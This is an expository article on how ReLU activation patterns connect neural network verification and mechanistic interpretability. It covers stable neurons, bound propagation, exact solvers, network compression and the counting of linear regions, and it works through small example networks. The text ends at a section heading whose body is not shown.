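# Neuron activation patterns as a link between neural network verification and interpretability

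## What is an activation pattern, and why do two fields study it?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. In many networks, the neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. So for any given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and the list of these states across the whole network is the input's activation pattern. The pattern matters because, on all inputs that share it, the network only multiplies by one matrix and adds one constant vector.

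Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about a network's outputs that hold for every input in some range. Activation patterns are the cases such a proof has to cover. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a network arrives at its outputs, and activation patterns are one possible unit for describing what the network does.

Researchers have begun to combine the two fields. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to support interpretability findings about image classifiers with proofs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses one to bound how much an interpretable replacement for part of a language model can differ from the original. The value of this work depends on whether proofs about on/off states help explain how a network works, and on whether such explanations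 make verification easier.

### From a pattern to a linear map

A neuron multiplies each incoming value by its weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias. If z is this total, the neuron outputs max(0, z). It is on when z is above zero and off otherwise. Calling it off at z = 0 is a convention, since the output there is zero either way. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, also count it as off, which keeps neighbouring regions from overlapping.

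The max is the only step in such a network that is not linear, and a known pattern removes it. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give each layer a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying the layer's totals by D then gives exactly what the ReLUs would give. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃. For an input x whose pattern corresponds to D₁ and D₂, the output is

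f(x) = W₃ D₂ (W₂ D₁ (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = (W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁) x + (W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ b₁ + W₃ D₂ b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is a single matrix and the second is a single vector, so the function is an affine map, though people often call it "linear". The derivation is exact, and adding layers only makes the products longer.

The same substitution shows the shape of the set of inputs that share a pattern. Once the states of the earlier neurons are known, each neuron's z is an affine function of x, so "this neuron is on" is a linear inequality that divides the input space in two along a flat boundary. Inputs with a given pattern satisfy one such inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, which may extend to infinity. The set of inputs that share one activation pattern is called a linear region, though some authors define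 the term differently, which matters mainly for counting regions. Together, the regions cover the whole input space.

In layers after the first, a neuron's switching boundary can bend where earlier neurons switch. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives a small example with ReLU(x1−x2) and ReLU(x1+x2) in the first layer. A second-layer neuron adds these two outputs and subtracts 1. Where both first-layer neurons are on, the second-layer neuron switches along the vertical line x1 = 1/2. Where only one is on, it switches along a diagonal line. Its full boundary is a line with two corners, and the network has seven regions in all. Within each region formed by the first layer, the boundary is still straight because the states of the earlier neurons are constant there.

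### A network with three neurons

An even simpler network shows most of what matters. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three neurons in one layer:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h3 = ReLU(x1 − 3),

with output f = h1 + h2 − h3. Three neurons with two states each allow eight conceivable patterns.

| Pattern (h1, h2, h3) | Inputs that produce it | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | x1 > x2, x1 > −x2, x1 ≤ 3 | 2·x1 |
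| on, on, on | x1 > x2, x1 > −x2, x1 > 3 | x1 + 3 |
| on, off, off | x2 ≥ x1, x2 > −x1, x1 ≤ 3 | x1 + x2 |
| on, off, on | x2 ≥ x1, x1 > 3 | x2 + 3 |
| off, on, off | x2 < x1, x2 ≤ −x1, x1 ≤ 3 | x1 − x2 |
| off, on, on | x2 ≤ −x1, x1 > 3 | 3 − x2 |
| off, off, off | x1 ≤ x2, x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 |
| off, off, on | none | – |

The last pattern cannot occur. If h1 and h2 are both off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Adding these gives x1 ≤ 0, but h3 is on only when x1 > 3. So seven of the eight patterns occur over the whole plane. Networks usually have fewer patterns than the number of on/off combinations, and the gap widens as they grow. Sudjianto and colleagues build a toy network with six neurons in two layers and find that 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. In one part of its input space, the four second-layer neurons turn on in a strict order as a single quantity rises, so no input there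 can turn on the last two without the first two.

Restricting the inputs leaves fewer possible patterns. Over the box where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, x1 is always below 3, so h3 is always off and four patterns remain. Over the smaller box where x1 lies between 1 and 2 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.5, and x1 − 3 is at most −1, so the only possible pattern is (on, on, off). With D = diag(1, 1, 0), the matrix product is (2, 0) and the constant is 0, so f = 2·x1 exactly and x2 has no effect on the output.

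That last sentence describes the inside of the network as well as its output. The input x2 enters the computation, but it raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount, so its effects cancel when the output layer adds the two.

### What a verifier has to settle

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and checks whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) write this as an implication from an input property to an output property. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the input property but leads to an output that violates the output property.

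The standard example is local robustness. A classifier of handwritten digits is locally robust around an image of a 7 if it still outputs "7" however the pixels change, as long as each changes by no more than some small amount. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many such images. A verifier either proves the property, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer. The field's annual competition gives 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool that guesses would therefore need more than fifteen correct answers for every wrong one to finish with a positive score.

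The three-neuron network is small enough to check by hand. Only one pattern occurs on the small box, so f = 2·x1 there, and since x1 is at most 2, f is at most 4. The larger box has four patterns, and f is at most 2 on it because each pattern's map stays at or below 2 on its region. A bound of 1.5 fails there, since the input (1, 0) gives 2.

Verification is hard because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can need time that grows very rapidly with network size in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. By considering a neuron's two states separately only when necessary, the solver proved several properties of these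 networks, including that they always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Current tools rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron's total, and on branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. The 2026 competition's benchmarks range from those same aircraft networks to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

A verifier's finished proof is about a network's outputs, but in producing it the verifier also proves facts about the network's neurons, such as "h3 stays off throughout this box". A neuron that provably keeps one state across the whole input region is called a stable neuron. Verifiers establish these facts to shorten the search rather than to explain the network, but they are still precise, proved statements about its internal parts, which are rare in interpretability.

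### What an interpreter wants to know

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, which characterises how the model computes an output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a stricter definition that requires translating those computations into algorithms people can understand. An affine map taken from an activation pattern clearly describes an internal computation, but it is much less clear whether the map is an understandable algorithm, as the second definition requires.

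Interpretability researchers came to activation patterns for two reasons. One was that they wanted explanations that are true by construction. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) objected that existing methods, which visualise neurons or fit a simpler model around a prediction, aren't guaranteed to describe what the network does. They required an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. Their method explains a prediction with the linear classifier for the input's activation pattern. This explanation is exact, and it is the same for every input in the same polytope.

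The other reason was dissatisfaction with single neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things a person would see as unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in an image classifier that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists and to words like "small" and "tired". A common remedy is to look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But Black and colleagues point out that scaling up the activations in one layer, without changing their direction, may push some later neurons across their thresholds, so that the later layers represent something else. This doesn't happen within a single polytope, because no neuron switches there. They therefore use the pattern to identify both a region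 and the pathway that information takes through the network. They acknowledge that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions, that their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that they are worth using only if they predict more than directions do.

Most current work describes mechanisms in other terms, such as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* adds that it should be the smallest such subset. Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the activations of some parts with other values, such as zero, an average or the values from a different input, and observing how the output changes. A circuit or other explanation is faithful if its computation matches the network's, within a stated tolerance and on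 stated inputs, though usage of the term varies. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often consider a circuit faithful when it is both necessary for the behaviour (removing the circuit impairs it) and sufficient (the circuit produces it alone). Hadad and colleagues instead fix a tolerance δ and require the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's for every input in a continuous region.

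In the three-neuron network, how well a proposed circuit matches f depends on the patch values and the inputs checked. If h1 alone is proposed as the circuit for f on the small box, patching h2 and h3 with zero makes the output wrong by up to 2.5. Patching h2 with 1.5 instead, its average over the box, reduces the largest error to 1. With that patch, the error is zero at the centre of the box, (1.5, 0), so anyone who checked only that input would report a perfect match. The circuit {h1, h2} is exact everywhere in the box when h3 is patched with zero, but it is off by 2 on every input in the box when h3 is patched with 2, the value it takes at the input (5, 0).

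### Four tests of a usable mechanistic claim

A mechanistic claim is a statement about how a network's internal parts produce its output. Researchers have no agreed standard for when such a claim is good enough to rely on. Barez and colleagues criticize incompatible metrics, cherry-picked examples and missing baselines, and propose scoring methods on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The four tests below are a narrower working standard for claims that a proof might support, and neither field has adopted them.

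1. The claim states its scope, that is, the inputs it covers.
2. On those inputs it is exact, or it comes with a bound on its error.
3. It holds up when someone intervenes on the parts it names.
4. A person can read it and attach a meaning to it.

A claim's scope comes first because a claim that is true for some inputs can be false for others nearby. "The output is 2·x1" is exact on the small box but wrong at (0, 1), where f is 1. Real models show the same fragility. Ladner and Althoff studied the language model GPT-2 using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to restate the model's internal state in a sparser, more readable form. They compared the autoencoder's 20 most active features before and after replacing one word of the input with a synonym. The average overlap between the two sets was at most 0.37, where 1 means identical. Some of that change may be genuine, since GPT-2 also changed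 its next-word prediction for 21% of such replacements. Either way, an explanation of the model's behavior on the original sentence may not apply to its paraphrase.

An error bound covers the worst case, whereas most of the scores that Barez and colleagues propose are averages over a sample of prompts. They note that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. A circuit can score well on average and still fail completely on some input. A bound has to account for any such failure, although it may be too loose to be of much use. Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in faithful when its δ is "sufficiently small" but set no threshold, so how small the error has to be remains a judgement.

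Intervening on neurons can distinguish a claim about mechanism from a claim about outputs. On the small box, the three-neuron network f and a one-neuron network, g = 2·ReLU(x1), both compute 2·x1, and a verifier could prove them equal there. Yet g never uses x2, while f uses it twice and cancels it. If h1 and h2 cancel x2, then holding h2 at a constant 1.5 should make the output depend on x2, which the formula 2·x1 alone does not predict. The output does depend on x2 after this change, becoming x1 + x2 + 1.5. In deeper networks, patching one neuron also changes the totals that later neurons receive, and may switch some of them on or off. Proving a pattern for every input in a box therefore does not by itself establish anything about the patched network, so a proof has to cover the intervention explicitly.

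Meaning is the hardest requirement to define, and no theorem can guarantee it. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing whether people given the explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people without it. A proof that the dog-nose-and-metal-pole neuron is on for every image in a region could satisfy the other three requirements and still leave a reader unsure what the neuron had detected. An affine map over the 150,528 input values of a large image classifier is exact on its region, but a reader would have to interpret 150,528 coefficients for each output. Even the account of the three-neuron network meets the requirement only partly, because readers can follow the cancellation but x1 and x2 do not represent anything.

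## What does it mean to prove that a neuron never changes state?

To prove a neuron stable, a verifier has to find the range of the neuron's total, z, over the input region. The neuron is always off if z never rises above zero there, and counts as always on if z never falls below zero (z = 0 can count as either state). If z takes both positive and negative values, the neuron is unstable.

This is easy to settle in the first layer. The inputs in a box vary independently, so z is lowest when each input is at whichever end of its range lowers z, and highest when each is at the opposite end. It is harder in later layers, where a neuron receives the outputs of other neurons. Those outputs all depend on the same input, so they can't take every combination of values.

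### Bounding a neuron's total

The earlier three-neuron network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). We add a second-layer neuron, h4 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5). The region is the small box, with x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. On the small box, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.5 and 2.5, so h1 and h2 do too. Adding the two lower ends and subtracting 1.5 gives −0.5, and doing the same with the upper ends gives 3.5. The range [−0.5, 3.5] contains zero, so h4 stays undecided. These limits are correct but too wide, because h1 reaches 0.5 only when x2 is −0.5 and h2 only when x2 is 0.5, so no input produces both at once.

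Linear bounds avoid this by passing formulas in terms of the inputs, rather than numbers, from layer to layer. Both first-layer neurons are always on in the box, so h1 equals x1 + x2 and h2 equals x1 − x2. Adding the formulas cancels x2, so the total of h4 is 2·x1 − 1.5. This lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which proves that h4 is always on. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) uses the same cancellation to tighten interval arithmetic. In the third layer of the paper's digit classifiers, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%, and the tightened version by less than 36.8%.

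If an earlier neuron is unstable, no single linear formula equals its output, so bound propagation methods such as CROWN enclose the output, ReLU(z), between two lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1, and some tools search for the best α. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the limits depend only on the network's inputs, then computes their extremes over the input box.

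The bounds from the two lines can be too loose to prove that a neuron never changes state. Another second-layer neuron, h5 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5), is always off on the larger box where x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 there. The linear bounds can't prove this. The totals of h1 and h2 each range from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each is z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This shows only that the total of h5 is at most 0.5, and proving that h5 is always off requires a bound of 0 or less.

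| Method | Total of h4, small box | Total of h5, larger box |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 3.5, undecided | −2.5 to 1.5, undecided |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 to 2.5, always on | −2.5 to 0.5, undecided |
| Exact | 0.5 to 2.5, always on | −2.5 to −0.5, always off |

Proving a neuron unstable requires one input that turns it on and another that turns it off, so failing to prove it stable does not prove it unstable.

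### Exact answers

An exact method has to treat a neuron's two states as separate possibilities. One way is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the usual encoding. Each neuron gets a variable s, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities that tie its output h to its total z:

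h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − s), h ≤ u·s.

With s = 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and with s = 0, they force h to be 0. The solver then looks for the largest and smallest total that a later neuron can receive. If s can be fractional, the problem becomes much easier to solve, but the bounds are loose again. At the input (1, 0), for example, s = 0.75 allows h1 and h2 to be 1.5 each, although both are actually 1. Requiring s to be 0 or 1 rules this out and gives the true maximum for h5, −0.5.

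The other exact route is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove that h5 is always off, the solver searches for an input in the box that makes the total of h5 positive. If no such input exists, the neuron is always off. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues tested on aircraft networks, is an SMT solver. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Reluplex starts by repairing violated ReLU conditions one at a time. If it has repaired the same condition more than a set number of times, it splits the problem in two. One half adds z ≥ 0 and h = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The original problem has no solution exactly when neither half has one.

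The splitting for h5 can be followed by hand. If h1 is off, the total of h5 is h2 − 2.5, which is at most −0.5 because h2 is at most 2. If h1 is on, linear bounds still allow a total of 0.5, so the verifier has to split on h2 as well. With h2 off, the total is at most 2 − 2.5, and with h2 on, it is 2·x1 − 2.5. Neither exceeds −0.5, which completes the proof.

This method is called branch and bound. Each case is a partial activation pattern, which fixes some neurons and leaves the rest free, and the verifier applies its fast bounds to each case before splitting it further. The first case above did not require fixing h2, so three cases covered all four patterns. On a large network, most of the saved computation comes from settling cases early like this, and the amount saved depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits first.

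### Why only unstable neurons are expensive

A verifier never needs to split a stable neuron into cases, because it can replace the ReLU with the identity function if the neuron is always on, or with zero if it is always off, and both are linear. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. In the worst case, the verifier must check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for the first network and 2²⁰⁰ for the second.

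A neuron can also become stable partway through the search. If the region lets x1 go up to 5, h3 = ReLU(x1 − 3) starts out unstable. Once the search has fixed h1 and h2 off, x1 can't be positive, so h3 must be off too. Duong and colleagues built their verifier, VeriStable, to look for newly stable neurons at every step. In their worked example, which has four hidden neurons, a first round of bounds puts one neuron's total between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower limit to 0, which makes the neuron stable and leaves three to consider. The verifier then splits on one of those three. It proves the property when that neuron is off, so the search continues with the neuron on. VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the tool it extends, though part of that gain came from searching several cases in parallel and from restarting the search.

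No known method can quickly decide in every case whether a neuron is stable. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) proves that this problem is NP-hard, like verification itself. The proof starts from the known result that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's output is always at least zero. Adding a ReLU after the output creates a neuron whose input is the old output, so a fast test for that neuron's stability would also quickly answer whether the output is always at least zero.

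The difficulty doesn't require a deep network. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, translates random logic puzzles into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Verifying such a network amounts to solving the puzzle. Verification is this hard only in the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

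The regular track of that competition set 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. Splitting made a large difference, as a deliberately minimal entrant that relies on CROWN-type bounds and never splits proved only 544 properties.

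That 94% is weak evidence about large networks, because so many of the problems come from small ones. Nearly a third of the total, 1,080 problems, concern two sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The largest network, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for 18. Those 18 vary widely in difficulty, from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values. The size of the region matters as much as the parameter count, since most neurons are stable over a tiny region.

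Harder problems are easy to find in networks of moderate size. In tests for another benchmark, α,β-CROWN was given 1,000 seconds per problem on six convolutional image classifiers, all trained specifically to make their robustness easier to certify. It still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts, and on 14% of the attempts for one of the networks.

A verifier's proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Most verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to a boundary can fall on different sides of it in different software. For a statement about one neuron, rounding matters most when the bound is close to zero. Ladner and colleagues propose,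 as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to output proofs of the properties they claim to have established so that others can check them.

### Simplifying a network without changing it

The most direct use of stability is to make a network smaller. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) do this for an image classifier, using neurons that are stable on every image with pixel values in the permitted range. They delete neurons that are always off. If an always-on neuron's incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on neurons, they fold its contribution into those neurons and delete it. If every neuron in a layer is stable, they remove the whole layer. The smaller network gives exactly the same output as the original on every permitted image.

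To find the stable neurons, Serra and colleagues first run the training images through the network. Any neuron that turns on for one image and off for another is unstable. A mixed-integer program then searches for inputs that put the remaining neurons into states not yet seen. Once it proves that no such input exists, all the neurons that have shown only one state are stable. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this method was 183 times faster at the median than an earlier one that examined neurons separately.

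How much they could remove depended on training. With ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, set at a level that did not reduce accuracy, they removed up to 56% of the connections in CIFAR-10 classifiers. In sufficiently large digit classifiers, they removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. Without the penalty, they could remove almost nothing. The networks were also small. The largest had five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two of 800, and the search needed a lot of computation as the networks grew.

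The usual way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights first. Serra and colleagues deleted some connections with large weights, because a large weight can lead into a neuron that never turns on. They found that the usual method would have kept some of the connections they deleted until it had removed about 99% of all connections.

Zhong and colleagues simplify a network only for the input region specified by the property they want to verify. Their method, REDNet, uses CROWN bounds to find stable neurons, deletes those that are always off, and merges those that are always on into a smaller set. It works backwards from the last hidden layer because the number of merged neurons depends on the size of the layer that follows. The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and 95 times fewer in the best case. Verification speed improved less, with α,β-CROWN running 1.5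 times faster on average and another verifier, PRIMA, nearly twice as fast.

Their worked example also reads well as an explanation. It has two inputs, two outputs and five ReLUs. On the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, one ReLU is always off and three are always on. Substituting these facts leaves

y1 = x1 − x2 + 1 − h and y2 = 3·x1 + x2 + 7 + h,

where h is the output of the one remaining unstable neuron. Everything nonlinear that the network does in this box happens in h, and it lowers one output by exactly as much as it raises the other. That is a mechanistic claim with a stated scope and no error, and a reader can follow it. On a large network, the same substitution would give a formula too long to read.

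### Training for stability, and settling for almost

Because stable neurons are convenient, Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have more of them by adding a term to the training objective for each neuron, −tanh(1 + u·l), where u and l are the upper and lower bounds on the neuron's total. When the bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is negative. When they have opposite signs, the product is negative and the term can rise towards 1, so training discourages bounds that straddle zero.

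On handwritten digits, one setting left only 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Milder settings lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification between 4 and 13 times faster. Colour photographs were harder. For the larger of two perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, the verifier could prove 20% of test images robust within 120 seconds, up from 7%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 51% to 40%, and accuracy under a strong simulated attack fell from 31% to 27%. By that last measure the network had become slightly less robust, so the verifier proved more images robust because it could finish more of the proofs in time.

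A network trained this way has more neurons with a provably constant role, but that simplicity comes from the training method. Ordinary training would have produced a different network, and an interpreter's claims about this one don't carry over to it.

Plate and colleagues alter trained networks for use inside larger optimisation problems, such as planning aviation fuel production. They first remove neurons proved to be always off. Then they look for "almost stable" neurons, meaning those that keep one state on at least 90% of sampled inputs, and shift their biases so that they keep one state on all the sampled inputs. They also merge neurons that behave nearly alike, and adjust later biases to offset the average error. In the fuel-planning problem, these changes cut computing time by 40 to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. For one chemical process, the solver finished none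 of five problems in two hours with the largest original networks, which were trained without a weight penalty. With the altered versions, it finished all five, in under three minutes on average.

The simplified network only approximates the original. Its error on test data was usually small, but in a few networks the standard settings were too permissive and accuracy dropped noticeably. Plate and colleagues measured that error only on samples, so a mechanism found in the simplified network remains a hypothesis about the original.

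### What an interpreter gains from a stable neuron

A proof that a neuron is off throughout a region meets the first two tests of a usable mechanistic claim, since it has a stated scope and no error. It also supports one kind of intervention. Deleting the neuron changes nothing for any input in the region, and neither does deleting all the proved-off neurons together, because each contributes zero. Patching experiments rarely provide that assurance. The proof also refutes any proposed circuit for the region that relies on the neuron being active.

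The proof does not extend to other interventions. On the small box, h4 is always on, but replacing h2 with zero changes the total of h4 to h1 − 1.5, which ranges from −1 to 1, so h4 becomes unstable.

A proof for one box also holds for every smaller box inside it, but not for inputs outside it. For example, the small box begins at x1 = 1, so the nearby input (0.7, 0) is outside it, and there the total of h4 is −0.1 and the neuron is off. In an image classifier, the box often contains only barely visible changes to one photograph. A proof that neuron 212 is off for a photograph of a dog then applies to that photograph and its near copies, but may not hold for another picture of the same dog.

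A neuron's stability also doesn't indicate its importance. An always-on neuron passes its total along unchanged, and that total may carry most of the information behind the decision, while an unstable neuron may have an outgoing weight so small that its switching hardly matters. Sorting neurons into stable and unstable shows where the network can depart from linear behaviour within the region, which helps in deciding where to look, but it doesn't rank neurons by their effect on the output.

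Even the number of stable neurons can mislead, because it depends on how a network is written. A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter takes an existing network and produces an equivalent one in which stable neurons have become unstable, to make verification harder. For example, on the small box, where h1 equals x1 + x2, we can replace h1 with 1.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2). This uses two unstable neurons instead of one stable one but leaves the function on the box unchanged. A mechanistic claim can legitimately depend on such details because it is about a particular network's parts. But a high count of unstable neurons may reflect only how the network expresses the task, rather than how complicated the task is.

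Proving that a neuron never changes state does not explain what the neuron means, and a neuron that is off throughout a region gives an interpretability researcher nothing to study there. The formula behind the bound can be more informative than the bound. For h4, the linear method produced 2·x1 − 1.5, which shows that the neuron depends only on x1. Verifiers routinely compute such formulas but discard them once they no longer need the bound.

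### Proved off and never seen on

Researchers often call a neuron dead because no input in some sample activated it. This does not prove that the neuron is always off, because an input outside the sample might activate it. Serra and colleagues found that, on average, 32% of the neurons in their digit classifiers and 41% of those in their CIFAR-10 classifiers kept one state across the whole training set. On the test set, 1.16% and 0.60% of these apparently stable neurons, respectively, changed state.

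So observation was a good guide to other images of the same kind, but it proved nothing about the remaining 99%, since the test set is only another sample. Xiao and colleagues relied on observation more aggressively. They replaced neurons that were active on fewer than 10% of training images with zero, and those inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity. Accuracy on digits fell from 98.99% to 98.94%. Observation is enough to keep a classifier accurate on ordinary images, but it is weak evidence about unusual or deliberately altered images, because a sample is likely to miss them.

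A proof can also cover too many inputs. Most images in the box of permitted pixel values are noise that nobody would recognise as a digit. A neuron that stays off for every handwritten digit may turn on for some of this noise, and a verifier will then correctly report it as unstable. Serra and colleagues tried narrowing the region by requiring the total brightness of an image to fall within the range seen in the data. This made the solver faster in about 70% of the cases that finished in time. Constraints like this bring the proved region closer to the inputs people care about, but nobody can write the set of all handwritten digits as a list of inequalities.

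The difference between the two kinds of evidence is larger in language models. A neuron that stays inactive over a large sample of text might still respond to a rare name, a programming language or a script that the sample left out. Many recent models also replace ReLUs with smooth functions that have no exact off state, so calling a neuron dead requires choosing how close to zero counts as off. To prove that a language model's neuron stays off, a verifier would need bounds that hold for every sequence of tokens in some stated set. The competition's vision transformer benchmark, which uses a related architecture, suggests how far verifiers are from doing this. Its two networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the problems allow each pixel to change by no more than 1/255 of its range.

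## Does the number of linear regions explain what a network does?

Every unstable neuron can add activation patterns, and so linear regions, to the part of the input space under study. For more than a decade, theorists have used the number of regions to measure how complicated a function a network can express. Interpretability researchers might hope the number also helps explain what a particular network does, since a network with 40 regions seems to do something simpler than one with 4 million.

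### How many regions are possible?

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along one flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane in general. Counting regions then amounts to asking how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a d-dimensional space into. Zaslavsky answered this in 1975, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, apply the answer to ReLU networks. The maximum is

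C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes out of n. Three neurons and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which matches the seven regions of the three-neuron network. Its boundaries, x1 + x2 = 0, x1 − x2 = 0 and x1 = 3, reach the maximum because each pair crosses and no point lies on all three. Moving the last boundary to x1 = 0, where the other two cross, would leave six regions.

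When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives 2ⁿ regions, so every on/off combination can occur. With few inputs, the number of regions grows far more slowly as neurons are added. For example, 40 neurons with two inputs can produce at most 821 regions, even though there are about a trillion on/off combinations.

Extra layers can raise the number enormously. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) established this for very large networks, and Montúfar and colleagues strengthened the result with a construction that folds the input space. A simple fold needs two neurons:

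t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, so the next layer produces the same output for both, and its effect on one half of the interval is repeated on the other. Applying the same fold again splits the interval from 0 to 1 into four linear pieces, and a third fold makes eight. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21 pieces on a line.

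For d inputs and L layers of n neurons each, where n is at least d, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Five layers of eight neurons with two inputs can therefore have at least 2,424,832 regions, compared with 821 for the same 40 neurons in one layer. This is a result about the best possible weights. Small changes to those weights don't destroy the regions, so a network with random weights has some chance of having as many, but Montúfar and colleagues note that the chance may be very small.

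The opposite problem is to prove an upper limit on the number of regions that holds for any choice of weights. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened earlier limits by using the fact that a neuron that is off always outputs zero. In a region where few neurons in a layer are on, the next layer receives few independent quantities, so it has fewer directions in which to divide the region further. If all the neurons in a layer are off, no later neuron can divide the region at all. For a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons each, counting on/off combinations gives a limit of 64 regions, and the tighter formula gives 30. The example network of this shape that they draw has 20.

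A narrow early layer limits the number of regions, no matter how wide the later layers are. Depth can increase the number of regions exponentially in networks with few inputs relative to their size. This advantage disappears when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because a single layer can then have more regions than the same neurons divided equally among several layers. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels and a few hundred neurons, for example, has more inputs than neurons.

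### How many regions do trained networks have?

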